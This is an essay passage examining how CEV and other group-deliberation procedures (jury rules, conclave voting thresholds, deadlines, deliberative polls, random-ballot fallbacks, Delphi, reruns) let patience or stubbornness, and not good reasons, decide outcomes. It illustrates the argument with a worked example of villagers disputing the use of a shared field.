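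Elster also warned, drawing on the economic theory of the second best, that when a situation falls short of the ideal in several ways, fixing one of them may make things worse. Unlimited time is one condition of ideal discussion. If some people still refuse to listen, or have more copies or more patience than others, removing the time limit may give them longer to use those advantages.

Other theorists accepted that something has to end the discussion. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that even ideal deliberation might not produce agreement, and should then conclude with a vote. Habermas later agreed that political deliberation has to end in majority decisions because of the pressure to decide, though the minority remains free to reopen the question. Neither was considering a discussion that nobody needs to finish. Whoever runs such a discussion still has to choose when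 to look at the result, which imposes a cutoff that the participants did not set.

Waiting for agreement does not settle when to stop deliberating, because the agreement may not last. *The consensus paradox* (2010) criticises theorists for studying how groups reach consensus while neglecting its effect on later deliberation. It calls agreements "perishables", made by particular people at a particular time, and argues that people still need to be able to argue for a position once everyone holds it. A simulated community that agreed in its three-hundredth year might disagree again in its four-hundredth.

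### How CEV counts a stubborn minority

Yudkowsky was aware of some of these problems in 2004. He defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little "spread" (unpredictability) or "muddle" (self-contradiction) in those wishes and no strong disagreement countering them. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and it falls as more people actively disagree. A slight, muddled preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

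Taken alone, this seems to reward stubbornness. After fifty years of argument, the people with the strongest feelings and the most settled philosophy may be the ones who never listened. Someone who took the other side seriously would probably hold their view with more qualifications.

The idea of muddle is a partial defence. Yudkowsky returns to Fred, who wants the diamond and believes it is in box A. If Fred adamantly refuses to consider that it might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty, his volition is muddled and counts for less. This works because Fred will eventually open the box. Someone who refuses to reconsider a moral question may never be surprised in the same way.

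Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. The narrower the set of futures that people want to avoid, the less agreement the AI needs. A stubborn minority could therefore block one particular outcome fairly easily, but could not steer everyone towards its own ideal or rule out most of what others might want.

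Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present self and their extrapolated wish "distance", and he wants it to weaken a wish to act much faster than a wish not to. If a group wore down its last opponents after a thousand years, their agreement would carry little weight as a reason to act, but a refusal that had lasted as long would lose much less of its force.

The most useful protection is that the AI does not need a verdict. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, it should "leave options open" and wait for people to decide. If the whole picture is too chaotic, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. In Arbital's account, the AI also leaves things alone where people's wishes do not cohere. A majority that can accept an open question has much less reason to pressure holdouts. The protection is weaker when leaving things open is dangerous, and Yudkowsky thought humanity was in great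 danger without such an AI.

Two days after writing the main text, he changed his mind about the rules. He wrote that they might create too much inertia, because people would need "unrealistic unanimity" to replace whatever the programmers had first chosen. He added that compromise is especially hard to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to do it. He therefore moved the rules into a group of "auxiliary dynamics", which suit a world that people might like to live in. They belong in the starting design only if they do not get in the way of improving it.

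He was worried about obstruction, which is a fair concern with any system that is easier to stop than to start. But the demoted rules include the ones that limit what a determined minority can impose, and he puts no other rule in their place. Arbital's later account keeps the general idea that a small group with strong feelings can prevail. In its example, a few people who care intensely about animals could protect them, because most others would gain little from hurting them. The example is attractive, partly because most readers would think the minority is right.

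### How long to extrapolate

The 2004 essay does not discuss fatigue, but it touches on duration. To explain what extrapolation would approximate, Yudkowsky mentions inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having them think for a year, and seeing what they would believe after "growing up for fifty years". He offers these as illustrations and gives no fixed length of time.

Elsewhere he suggests how the length might be set. He would not object to an AI that extrapolated far enough for people's wishes to cohere, tried one other order of calculation if that failed, and concluded that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense if that failed too. He adds conditions, including that the AI should search only a few possibilities and that a "Last Judge" should check the result. Even so, this is close to how a jury works, because discussion continues until there is agreement.

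Ending a discussion as soon as everyone agrees can make a coincidence look like a considered consensus. Suppose twelve people each pick one of two sides at random every day. The chance that all twelve agree on a given day is 1 in 2,048, so on average they become unanimous after about five and a half years.

Yudkowsky's idea of spread would address this case. The AI is supposed to consider a range of ways the future could go. The twelve would settle on one side in about half of them and on the other side in the rest, so the AI would see that the agreement was unpredictable and leave the question open. But suppose one of the twelve never gives in and the others occasionally do. The group would then end up with that person's view every time, and the result would look predictable. Checking for spread would not reveal that the agreement came from one person's persistence.

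Yudkowsky expected longer extrapolation to bring people together, because knowledge would remove disagreements that depend on errors of fact, and more thought would improve bad solutions to problems. He also argued that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. *CEV* argues instead that coherence should become harder to find, because extrapolation moves people from questions about how to treat their neighbours towards questions about how to design a universe. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but would design very different universes if they had complete power.

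One reader replied that social life makes people's behaviour converge quickly, but their values more slowly and less reliably. If that is right, a short extrapolation might mostly show people who have learned to get along, while in a long one their disagreements might surface or gradually disappear. Nobody has evidence on which would happen over fifty years.

### Predicting a discussion instead of holding it

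The AI may never simulate a room full of people. Yudkowsky says it would estimate what a whole population would want, and that something recognisable as individuals voting might or might not emerge. He also worried that a detailed simulation of a person might be a person, in which case the AI would have to use rougher predictions.

If the AI correctly predicts what people would believe after arguing for fifty years, its prediction will still reflect who would have given up. Leaving out that effect would mean predicting a different discussion, and somebody would have to specify which one.

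*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticizes Christiano's proposal for handing the hard part of the work to a group of simulated people. It proposes instead to discover how humans actually make choices, improve that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into the AI. This would avoid discussion altogether, so nobody could prevail by outlasting the others, but people also couldn't learn from each other.

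*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) describes a step towards CEV using language models, which is much closer to existing technology. Small groups of people would deliberate on questions about values, and a language model trained on the records would simulate similar deliberations on new questions, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or, later, which drugs are safe to approve. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, presented this as a personal idea rather than company policy.

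Simulated discussions of this kind would be about as long as the recorded ones, not a thousand years long. But the model would learn how people give in as well as how they argue. If quiet members of the recorded groups tended to accept the majority's view late in the afternoon because they wanted to leave, the simulated ones would probably also accept it late in the discussion, even though they don't get tired. Organisers could reduce this effect by recording better discussions.

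### Whether wiser people would behave this way

People who knew more, thought faster and had become who they wished to be might not act like tired jurors. They would not mistake repetition for evidence, and they might be ashamed to win an argument by outlasting someone. CEV's conditions are meant to remove such failings, so it may be unfair to judge CEV by people who still have them.

Knowing what a deadlock would actually lead to would certainly help holdouts. Johnny Galvan and some of Sundby's holdouts gave in without knowing this, and they needed that information more than another week to deliberate.

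Mathematical results also suggest that ideal reasoners would settle questions of fact. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and update them correctly cannot hold different estimates once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people can get close to agreement after a moderate number of messages, however much each of them knows. If two ideal reasoners were still arguing after a century, they would probably have started from different assumptions or want different things. More time to gather evidence would not remove either difference.

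Greater intelligence helps much less with the strategic side of endurance. The bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model already reason perfectly, and they pretend to be immovable because doing so benefits them. The jurors who become intransigent when delay hardly hurts them are also fully rational. More reasoning doesn't reliably protect against a majority's influence either, at least in language models, since those that reasoned at length were more likely than others to adopt the majority's answer in private.

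Better character might solve the strategic problem if everyone had it, but a single exception can be enough to undo this, because in the averaging model one member who never moves brings everyone else round. If people became wiser separately before they met, few might try to outlast the others. But Yudkowsky wants the AI to include the social influences that make people kinder, so some of that change has to happen during the discussion, before people have finished improving.

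Extrapolation might also work without much persuasion. In a reply to *CEV*, a writer who appears to be Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of extrapolating what a fundamentalist Christian would want. One is to tell a model of the person that God does not exist and watch them scream at the AI. The other is to give the model the AI's expectations about what will happen and see what the person would then want. The second involves no contest of wills and should work well for disagreements about facts, but it doesn't show how people with different values would affect one another.

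Even if idealised people by definition change their minds only for good reasons, an AI would still need to know what counts as a good reason. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* raises a related problem for the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. Carlsmith worries that the view is circular and may not give a definite answer, and doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how people would turn out. Similarly, Elster could list influences that undermine autonomy, such as conformity, but could not say in positive terms what autonomy was.

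One condition in CEV, that wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets a person exclude influences they do not want to count. The AI would settle what to include before working out what the person ends up wanting. If it asks the present Fred, he can tell it not to count any view he reached because somebody would not stop talking. After a thousand years of such talk, a later Fred might say he was grateful for it. The present Fred is safer to ask about pressure, but he has not heard the arguments, and he might also rule out conversations that would have taught him something.

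## Procedures that keep endurance from deciding

Fred can tell an AI to ignore any view he reached because somebody would not stop talking, but the AI then needs a way to limit or detect that pressure. Human groups have the same need and have tried procedures such as deadlines, private questionnaires and lotteries. Two other procedures would require rerunning a discussion or copying the people in it, so only a simulation could carry them out exactly.

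A single example can test most of these procedures. A hundred villagers own a field together. Seventy of them, the builders, want to put houses on it, and thirty, the keepers, want to leave it as a common. The village needs 80 votes to change how it uses land, so the builders have to win over ten keepers. Until they do, the field stays as it is.

### Rules that change with time

Cardinals elect a pope in a conclave, shut off from the outside world, and vote up to four times a day until a candidate has two-thirds of the votes. The Vatican's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), issued by Pope John Paul II, added a way out of deadlock. If cardinals had not agreed after three days of voting, they would pause for prayer and discussion, then hold up to three series of seven ballots, with a pause after each of the first two. If they still had no pope, a majority of them could decide to lower the threshold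 to more than half the votes.

Thomas Reese, a Jesuit writer on the Vatican, saw the flaw that same year. If a candidate won just over half the votes on the first afternoon, his supporters could wait about twelve days for the rule to change, so they had "no longer an incentive to find a consensus candidate", as the Irish Echo quotes Reese. In the National Catholic Reporter, he added that the minority would give in early to avoid a scandal and to avoid upsetting the man who was bound to become pope.

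A rule like this can therefore affect an election without anyone using it. Cardinals in the 2005 conclave told a reporter they had been very conscious that anyone who came close to a majority would be hard to stop. That conclave lasted only two days, so their memories are the only evidence that the rule mattered.

John Paul never explained the change. Reese guesses that he feared a long conclave, because he had also given the cardinals more comfortable rooms, which removed some of the discomfort that used to hurry them. If so, he faced a small version of the problem in a simulation, where waiting is easy and something other than discomfort has to end the contest.

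Benedict XVI, who was elected in 2005, restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007. John Paul had received many requests to do so, according to *Benedict XVI*, a report by the Italian news agency SIR. *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) gives the current rule. If the usual ballots fail, the cardinals spend a day in prayer and dialogue and then choose between the two leading candidates, who may not vote. The winner still needs two-thirds. Reese objects that if neither man can reach two-thirds, the cardinals can't compromise on a third candidate.

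The change moved the advantage of waiting from a majority to a blocking minority. The Catholic Register's *Some popes were elected unanimously but acclamation isn't an option now* reports that the 2025 conclave had 133 electors, so a pope needed 89 votes. Under the 1996 rule, 67 cardinals could have outwaited the rest and chosen the pope, whereas under the present rule 45 can block any candidate indefinitely. Because a blocking minority can't choose the pope by itself, it has more reason to bargain than a majority that only has to wait.

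England and Wales have let juries convict without unanimity since 1967. The *Juries Act 1974* now allows a judge to accept a verdict on which ten of twelve jurors agree, once the jury has deliberated for a reasonable time of at least two hours. If the verdict is guilty, the foreman must say in open court how many jurors dissented. Two holdouts can therefore keep their view and have the court record that someone disagreed, without having to pretend to agree, as American juries rehearse doing.

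Three holdouts can block a verdict that requires ten votes, but the majority needs to win over only one of them and can press whichever seems weakest. Once that juror gives way, the other two can't prevent a verdict. The rule shortens the contest and changes whom the majority presses, but a jury can still reach a verdict by wearing someone down.

Most juries never deliberate that long. The legal scholar Michael Zander reports in *What the Crown Court Study tells as to Whether Trial by Jury* that, in a 1992 survey of more than 8,000 jurors, 62% said their jury had taken less than two hours and 87% said less than four. Even so, between 12% and 16% of jury convictions each year from 2014 to 2019 were not unanimous, a total of 9,516, according to APPEAL (2024), a charity that wants England to return to unanimity.

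APPEAL names more than fifty people whose majority convictions the courts later overturned. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Malkinson, of rape by ten votes to two in 2004, and the Court of Appeal cleared him in 2023, so the two dissenters were right. But the list doesn't show how many dissenters would have held out if the rule had required unanimity, or how many innocent people unanimous juries convicted. Zander (2024), in *Zander's reflections*, was sceptical of the proposal to abolish majority verdicts.

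In a simulation where waiting carries no penalty, a voting threshold that falls over time hardly differs from a low one. If the village required 80 votes at its first thirty meetings and 51 after that, the builders could sit through thirty meetings and then need only 51 votes. Simulated builders with unlimited patience would also wait if the threshold fell after thirty thousand meetings.

### Deadlines

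A deadline can also end the discussion without either side winning. In *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) studied two people who must choose between two options and toss a coin if they still disagree when time runs out. In one example, a university department is making a single appointment, and two committee members each back a candidate in their own field. Each member knows privately whether their own candidate is outstanding, and at most one of the candidates is.

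Suppose that an outstanding colleague is worth 10 points more to both members than an ordinary one, that each gains 5 points from a colleague in their own field, and that each loses 1 point for every week of delay. A member with an outstanding candidate never gives in. A member with an ordinary one would like to win but may be blocking someone much better, and the longer the other refuses, the more likely that is. The best deadline depends on how likely this member thinks it, at the start, that the other candidate is ordinary too. The paper's formulas give these results:

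| Initial chance that the other candidate is also ordinary | Best deadline |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None, because a member with an ordinary candidate gives in at once |
| 60% | 2.4 weeks |
| 70% | 3.8 weeks |
| 80% | None, because tossing a coin at once is better than waiting |

At 60%, a member with an ordinary candidate may give in at any time during the first 1.1 weeks. Nobody gives in for about the next nine days, and then any such member who is still holding out gives in just before the deadline. The committee would look deadlocked in the second week, though the members are only stalling. If the deadline were much earlier, they would do better to hold out and take their chance with the coin toss, while a later deadline would waste time. Damiano and colleagues also found that an unpredictable deadline never helps, because either no deadline or an immediate coin toss is at least as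 good.

*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) reviews bargaining experiments and reports that most agreements come in the final seconds, and that between a third and more than half of negotiations may fail, depending on the setting.

In the hiring example, the best deadline gets longer as the loss from each week of waiting shrinks. If a week takes off a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, the best deadline goes from 2.4 weeks to 24, and a member who waits to the end still loses 2.4 points. The prospect of that loss makes someone with an ordinary candidate give in. If members lose nothing by waiting, no deadline can work, because everyone will wait until the end and hope to win the toss. Damiano, Li and Suen (2010), in *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation*, found the same for repeated votes. With a fixed deadline, the benefit of delay disappears as the loss from each round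 falls to zero, but it remains if the group keeps the total loss constant instead.

A simulated committee would therefore have to make its members lose something, perhaps by shrinking the disputed budget each round. That would bring back the old difficulty that the same loss hurts some people more than others.

Many organisations set a minimum time instead, as English courts do. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a committee that can gather information before it votes on a project. In this model, a compulsory wait never improves the outcome, while a deadline usually does, because the committee never learns too little and often spends too long learning. An English jury gathers no new evidence while it waits, so this finding doesn't show that the two-hour minimum is a mistake.

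### No duty to agree

A majority presses holdouts because it needs their agreement. The political scientist James Fishkin removed that need in the deliberative poll, which he first proposed in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts from different sides. At the end they answer the original questions again in confidence, and the organisers publish the change in their answers. Participants don't vote as a group or write a joint statement.

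Texas electricity companies ran these polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the state later built a great deal of wind power.

Nobody in a deliberative poll can hold up a decision, so the others have no holdout to blame. The discussion ends on Sunday whatever anyone says. A stubborn participant can still influence the result, but only by changing what others write in private.

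Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls in 2022 and found that small groups did not routinely grow more alike, become more extreme or move towards the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin has an obvious interest in that finding, but a Colorado experiment gives it some outside support, because it left out several of his safeguards and got a worse result. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs in separate groups and asked each group to try to reach a decision. Afterwards, even the participants' anonymous answers were more extreme and more alike than before. But the groups were like-minded from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from having to agree.

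Asking people privately both before and after a discussion would also have helped Waters and Hans, who could not tell whether some jurors were reporting their initial or final view. Suppose the villagers discuss the field for a year and then vote openly, 90 to 10, for houses, with twenty keepers having changed sides. If a confidential questionnaire shows only 82 in favour, eight of the twenty merely went along, and the other twelve now say they want houses.

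The questionnaire doesn't explain why those twelve changed their minds. Some may have heard a good argument, and others may have stopped thinking of objections in the ninth month. Deliberative polls limit this risk mainly by being short. A fifty-year simulation with no duty to agree would lack that protection, though an AI could see everyone's private view at any moment.

A poll also leaves the decision to someone else. In Texas, regulators and companies could act on the results, but the villagers have to decide for themselves.

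### A fallback that waiting cannot improve

If a group must decide, it can fix in advance what will happen if it fails to agree. The choice of fallback settles who gains by waiting. For the village, four possible rules work out as follows:

| If there are never 80 votes for houses | Who gains by waiting | Result if nobody changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| After thirty meetings, 51 votes are enough | Builders | Houses |
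| The field stays as it is | Keepers | Common |
| The village tosses a coin | Keepers, compared with a majority vote | Even chance of each |
| The village draws one member's ballot at random | Neither | 70% chance of houses |

Under the random ballot, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the members. Nobody gains by voting for an option they don't want, and neither side improves its chance by refusing to talk for another year. If either side can call for the draw at any time, neither can threaten the other with endless delay.

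The draw also makes compromise easier to reach. Suppose builders rate houses at 100 points and the common at 0, and keepers the reverse. The draw is then worth 70 points to a builder and 30 to a keeper. A plan to build on half of the field and permanently protect the rest, which builders rate at 75 and keepers at 50, is better for everyone than the draw. In 2012 Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons described a voting method that uses this incentive to compromise. Every member names a favourite and a compromise. If all of them name the same compromise, it wins, and otherwise the group draws one of the favourites. A single member can still block the compromise, but the draw then decides the outcome.

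Endurance still has some influence. If building on 60% of the field is worth 85 points to builders and 35 to keepers, both sides also prefer that to the draw. The builders can then hold out for 60% and the keepers for half, and the more patient side may win. The fallback limits how much a side can lose by being outlasted.

The philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord recommend a similar rule for Bostrom's "moral parliament", an imaginary body whose delegates represent moral theories. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person deciding thinks it is to be true, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the delegates' votes. The delegates have a reason to bargain because even a small group has some chance of winning, so a large group can't be certain that it will.

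Actual groups rarely let chance decide anything important unless they are tied. Sweden's parliament drew lots after tied votes between 1973 and 1976, when two blocs held 175 seats each. A draw is harder to defend when the stakes are high and the sides are unequal. If most villagers thought the minority's plan was wicked and not just inconvenient, a 30% chance of carrying it out would seem absurd. A minority with a monstrous aim can also demand concessions for calling off the draw, which was Cederborg's objection to the original moral parliament. The village could exclude some options from the draw beforehand, but it would have to agree on which ones.

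It also has to decide when to count the shares. If it counts them after the discussion, every keeper who gives way adds a percentage point to the builders' chance, so the builders still gain by wearing people down. If it counts them at the start, neither pressure nor a good argument can change the odds. A private ballot after a short discussion is probably the best compromise.

A simulated group could divide some goods in proportion instead of drawing lots. It could also use "no decision" as its fallback, as CEV does when it leaves options open.

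### Counting an argument once

An argument that doubles the odds in favour of a claim should double them only once, however often it is repeated. A listener who treats ten repetitions as ten new arguments multiplies the odds by 1,024. People do make similar mistakes. In 2007 Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that hearing one member of a group state an opinion three times made it seem nearly as widespread as hearing it from three different members.

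RFC 7282 advises the chairs of internet standards groups to discount repetition, and American trial lawyers can object that a question has already been "asked and answered". The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, limits the effect of repetition by design. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, without knowing who the others are. An organiser summarises the answers, sometimes with the reasons, and the experts answer again. Nobody can raise their voice, and the summary can list a reason once even if twenty people gave it.

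The kind of feedback the organiser sends participants seems to matter a great deal. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi produces agreement efficiently but largely through pressure to conform, since participants who see the group's average move towards it. Gene Rowe and George Wright compared kinds of feedback in 1996. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. This fairly directly supports sending arguments without saying how many people hold each view, though the evidence comes from forecasting tasks with right answers.

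In the village, the builders make 70% of the speeches if everyone speaks equally often. A clerk might find that the speeches together contain four arguments for houses and five for the common. Each villager could read the nine arguments once, and again if they asked to, since people often need repetition to understand a difficult point.

However, the clerk has a lot of power. The clerk has to judge whether "the village needs young families" and "the school is losing pupils" are one argument or two, and a patient faction can keep producing slight variations. A list also favours reasons that are easy to write down, as the blackboards in Sundby's jury rooms did. In a simulation, the AI might do the clerk's job, and the participants would have to trust its summaries.

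Removing repetition protects people who change their views based on what they hear, but it doesn't help a keeper who has heard every argument, still disagrees, and gives in because her neighbours have stopped speaking to her.

### Running the discussion again

If one side won because it was more patient, more numerous or first to speak, changing that factor should change the result. A simulation could rerun the discussion from the start with one of these factors changed, and keep only the conclusions that stay the same. This test is an inference from the models of bargaining and opinion, not an established procedure, and nobody has tried it on a long simulated deliberation.

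An experiment on a simpler kind of group choice suggests what rerunning a group decision might show. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited more than 14,000 people to listen to 48 unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them into separate "worlds", and in eight of these people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere, so the researchers could not have told from a single world which songs had succeeded by chance.

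A retrial after a hung jury is a crude rerun of the case. About half of such retrials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, ended in acquittal, according to a remark from the 1960s that APPEAL quotes. Some of the first juries may have had ten votes to convict. But a retrial replaces all the jurors and often changes some of the evidence, so it can't isolate the effect of endurance.

Suppose the simulated village votes 90 to 10 for houses in the original run. The vote is 86 to 14 when the keepers speak first, 74 to 26 when the builders tire twice as fast, and 78 to 22 when each side has the same number of speakers. Most villagers vote for houses in every run, but only two of the four runs reach the 80 votes that the village requires. The test would therefore support the claim that a majority favours building and reject the claim that the village has agreed to it.

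The test would also catch agreement that one member produced by never giving in, which CEV's measure of spread misses. Changing that member's patience would reveal the cause, if someone thought to change it.

If a conclusion appears in only one run in twenty, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.95^*n*, so an AI would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would need that many for each setting it altered. If a detailed simulation of a person is itself a person, as Yudkowsky worried, the AI would be putting the same people through the same quarrel dozens of times.

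The harder problem is deciding which changes ought to make no difference. If the builders tire sooner, they have less time to explain a complicated argument, so a true conclusion may fail. Numbers can also matter legitimately, since seventy people who reached a view independently offer more evidence than thirty. And a large enough change will overturn almost anything, because builders with no patience would leave before the first meeting. The organisers would have to choose the range of changes before seeing any results. Even then, fifty years of conversation might be so sensitive to small differences that only vague conclusions survived.

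Some conclusions would survive for bad reasons. Every run starts with the same people, so a prejudice they all share will come through every time.

### Asking a copy from before the discussion

A simulation could also save a copy of each participant before anyone speaks. When the discussion ended, each copy would read the reasons for and against the winning view, in private and at its own pace, without learning who won or how many people agreed. If the reasons alone persuaded the copy, the original probably did not need wearing down. This is also an inference, not a tested method, though several experiments come close to parts of it.

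In 2014 Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning puzzles. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. Good arguments can change minds without a group, at least where a reader can check each step. Moral and political arguments may be much easier to get wrong.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has tried something similar with voters. A panel of about two dozen citizens studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010, 21 of the 24 members of the first panel opposed a measure for longer compulsory prison sentences. John Gastil and colleagues found in a survey experiment that people who read the panel's statement became less likely to support the measure, although it still passed. The statement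 included the panel's vote count, so readers may have been following the panel as well as its reasons.

A cleaner version would use several copies of each person. One would see only the reasons, and another only the vote count. A third could reconsider alone, as the language models in Hao and colleagues' study did.

For the village, the AI should test the builders as well as the twelve keepers who privately changed their minds. Suppose that the reasons persuade copies of five of those twelve, and that three builders' copies, reading the keepers' case in peace for the first time, change sides in the other direction. The successive counts would be:

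| How the AI asks | For houses | For the common |
|---|---|---|
| Private ballot before the discussion | 70 | 30 |
| Open vote afterwards | 90 | 10 |
| Private questionnaire afterwards | 82 | 18 |
| Copies who read only the reasons | 72 | 28 |

The proposal meets the village's 80-vote rule on the two middle counts but not on the last. Most of the change in votes came from something other than the written reasons.

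The copies can be too easy to persuade. After a year of argument, the builders know which phrases work, and a clever text might persuade a newcomer who would be more sceptical if they knew the subject better. Giving the copy both sides' reasons helps only if both sides had equal time to polish them. After fifty years, there might also be so many reasons that a copy that had to read them all could become as tired as the original.

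Copies can also be too hard to persuade, because some reasons make sense only to someone who has lived through certain things. One of the seven remaining converts may have changed her mind after a year of sitting beside a young couple who could not find a home. Her copy could read her account and understand every word without feeling its force. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when people cannot know beforehand what it will be like and it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. A parent might be right and still fail completely to explain why to a childless copy.

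The test can't distinguish this woman from a neighbour who changed his mind because he was sick of meetings, since both of their copies say no. The AI might give her copy a year with the couple, without the meetings or anyone asking for her vote. But the copy would probably grow fond of the couple, and people tend to take on the views of those they are fond of. If the AI removed the affection as well, the copy would be left with facts about housing that the woman already had.
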